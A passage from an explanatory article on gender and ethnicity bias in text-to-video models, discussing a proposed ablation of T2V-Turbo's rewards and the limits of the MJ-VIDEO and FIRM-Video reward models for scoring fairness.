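Li and colleagues have already trained two models that could largely settle the question. To measure each reward's contribution to video quality, they made one version of T2V-Turbo with HPSv2.1 alone and another with InternVideo2 alone. Running VideoBiasEval's ethnicity prompts on both would require generating 2,940 short videos per model. If the version with only HPSv2.1 showed about 60% men, the video reward must be cancelling HPSv2.1's effect. If it showed about 90%, the explanation would have to be the starting point, the number of steps or some other part of the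 training. Saved copies from the first few hundred steps would then help distinguish between these explanations.

### Adding fairness to a video reward

Developers could include fairness in what a reward model scores, rather than correcting the model's bias afterwards. *MJ-VIDEO* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a video reward model that does this. Human annotators compared 5,421 pairs of videos on five aspects, including bias and fairness in the representation of race, gender and age. The reward model scores each aspect, then combines the scores using weights that vary with the prompt and video. The weights add up to one, so a video with a poor fairness score can still receive the higher overall score if picture quality has more weight.

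Only about a dozen of the 1,085 pairs in the test set seem to have had a clear winner on fairness, which is too few to rank the judges reliably. This estimate comes from the results of the other AI models that Tong and colleagues tested as judges. The published shares of correct choices on fairness include 7.692%, 23.08% and 38.46%, which match one, three and five out of 13. Other results match fractions of 10 or 11.

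Some of the candidate videos came from InstructVideo, which showed White people in 98% of its person-only videos in VideoBiasEval. Annotators can't prefer a more varied mix of people if the videos they compare don't contain one.

A more basic difficulty is that this kind of reward model scores one video at a time, while a default shows up only across many videos. The reward model could penalize an offensive caricature, but to correct a default it would have to score a batch of videos from the same prompt together.

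Fairness may also be getting less attention in tests of newer reward models. *FIRM-Video* (2026) presents a video reward model and compares it with others on the same benchmark, but only for fit to the prompt, visual detail and consistency. It leaves out safety and fairness because the model isn't designed to score them.
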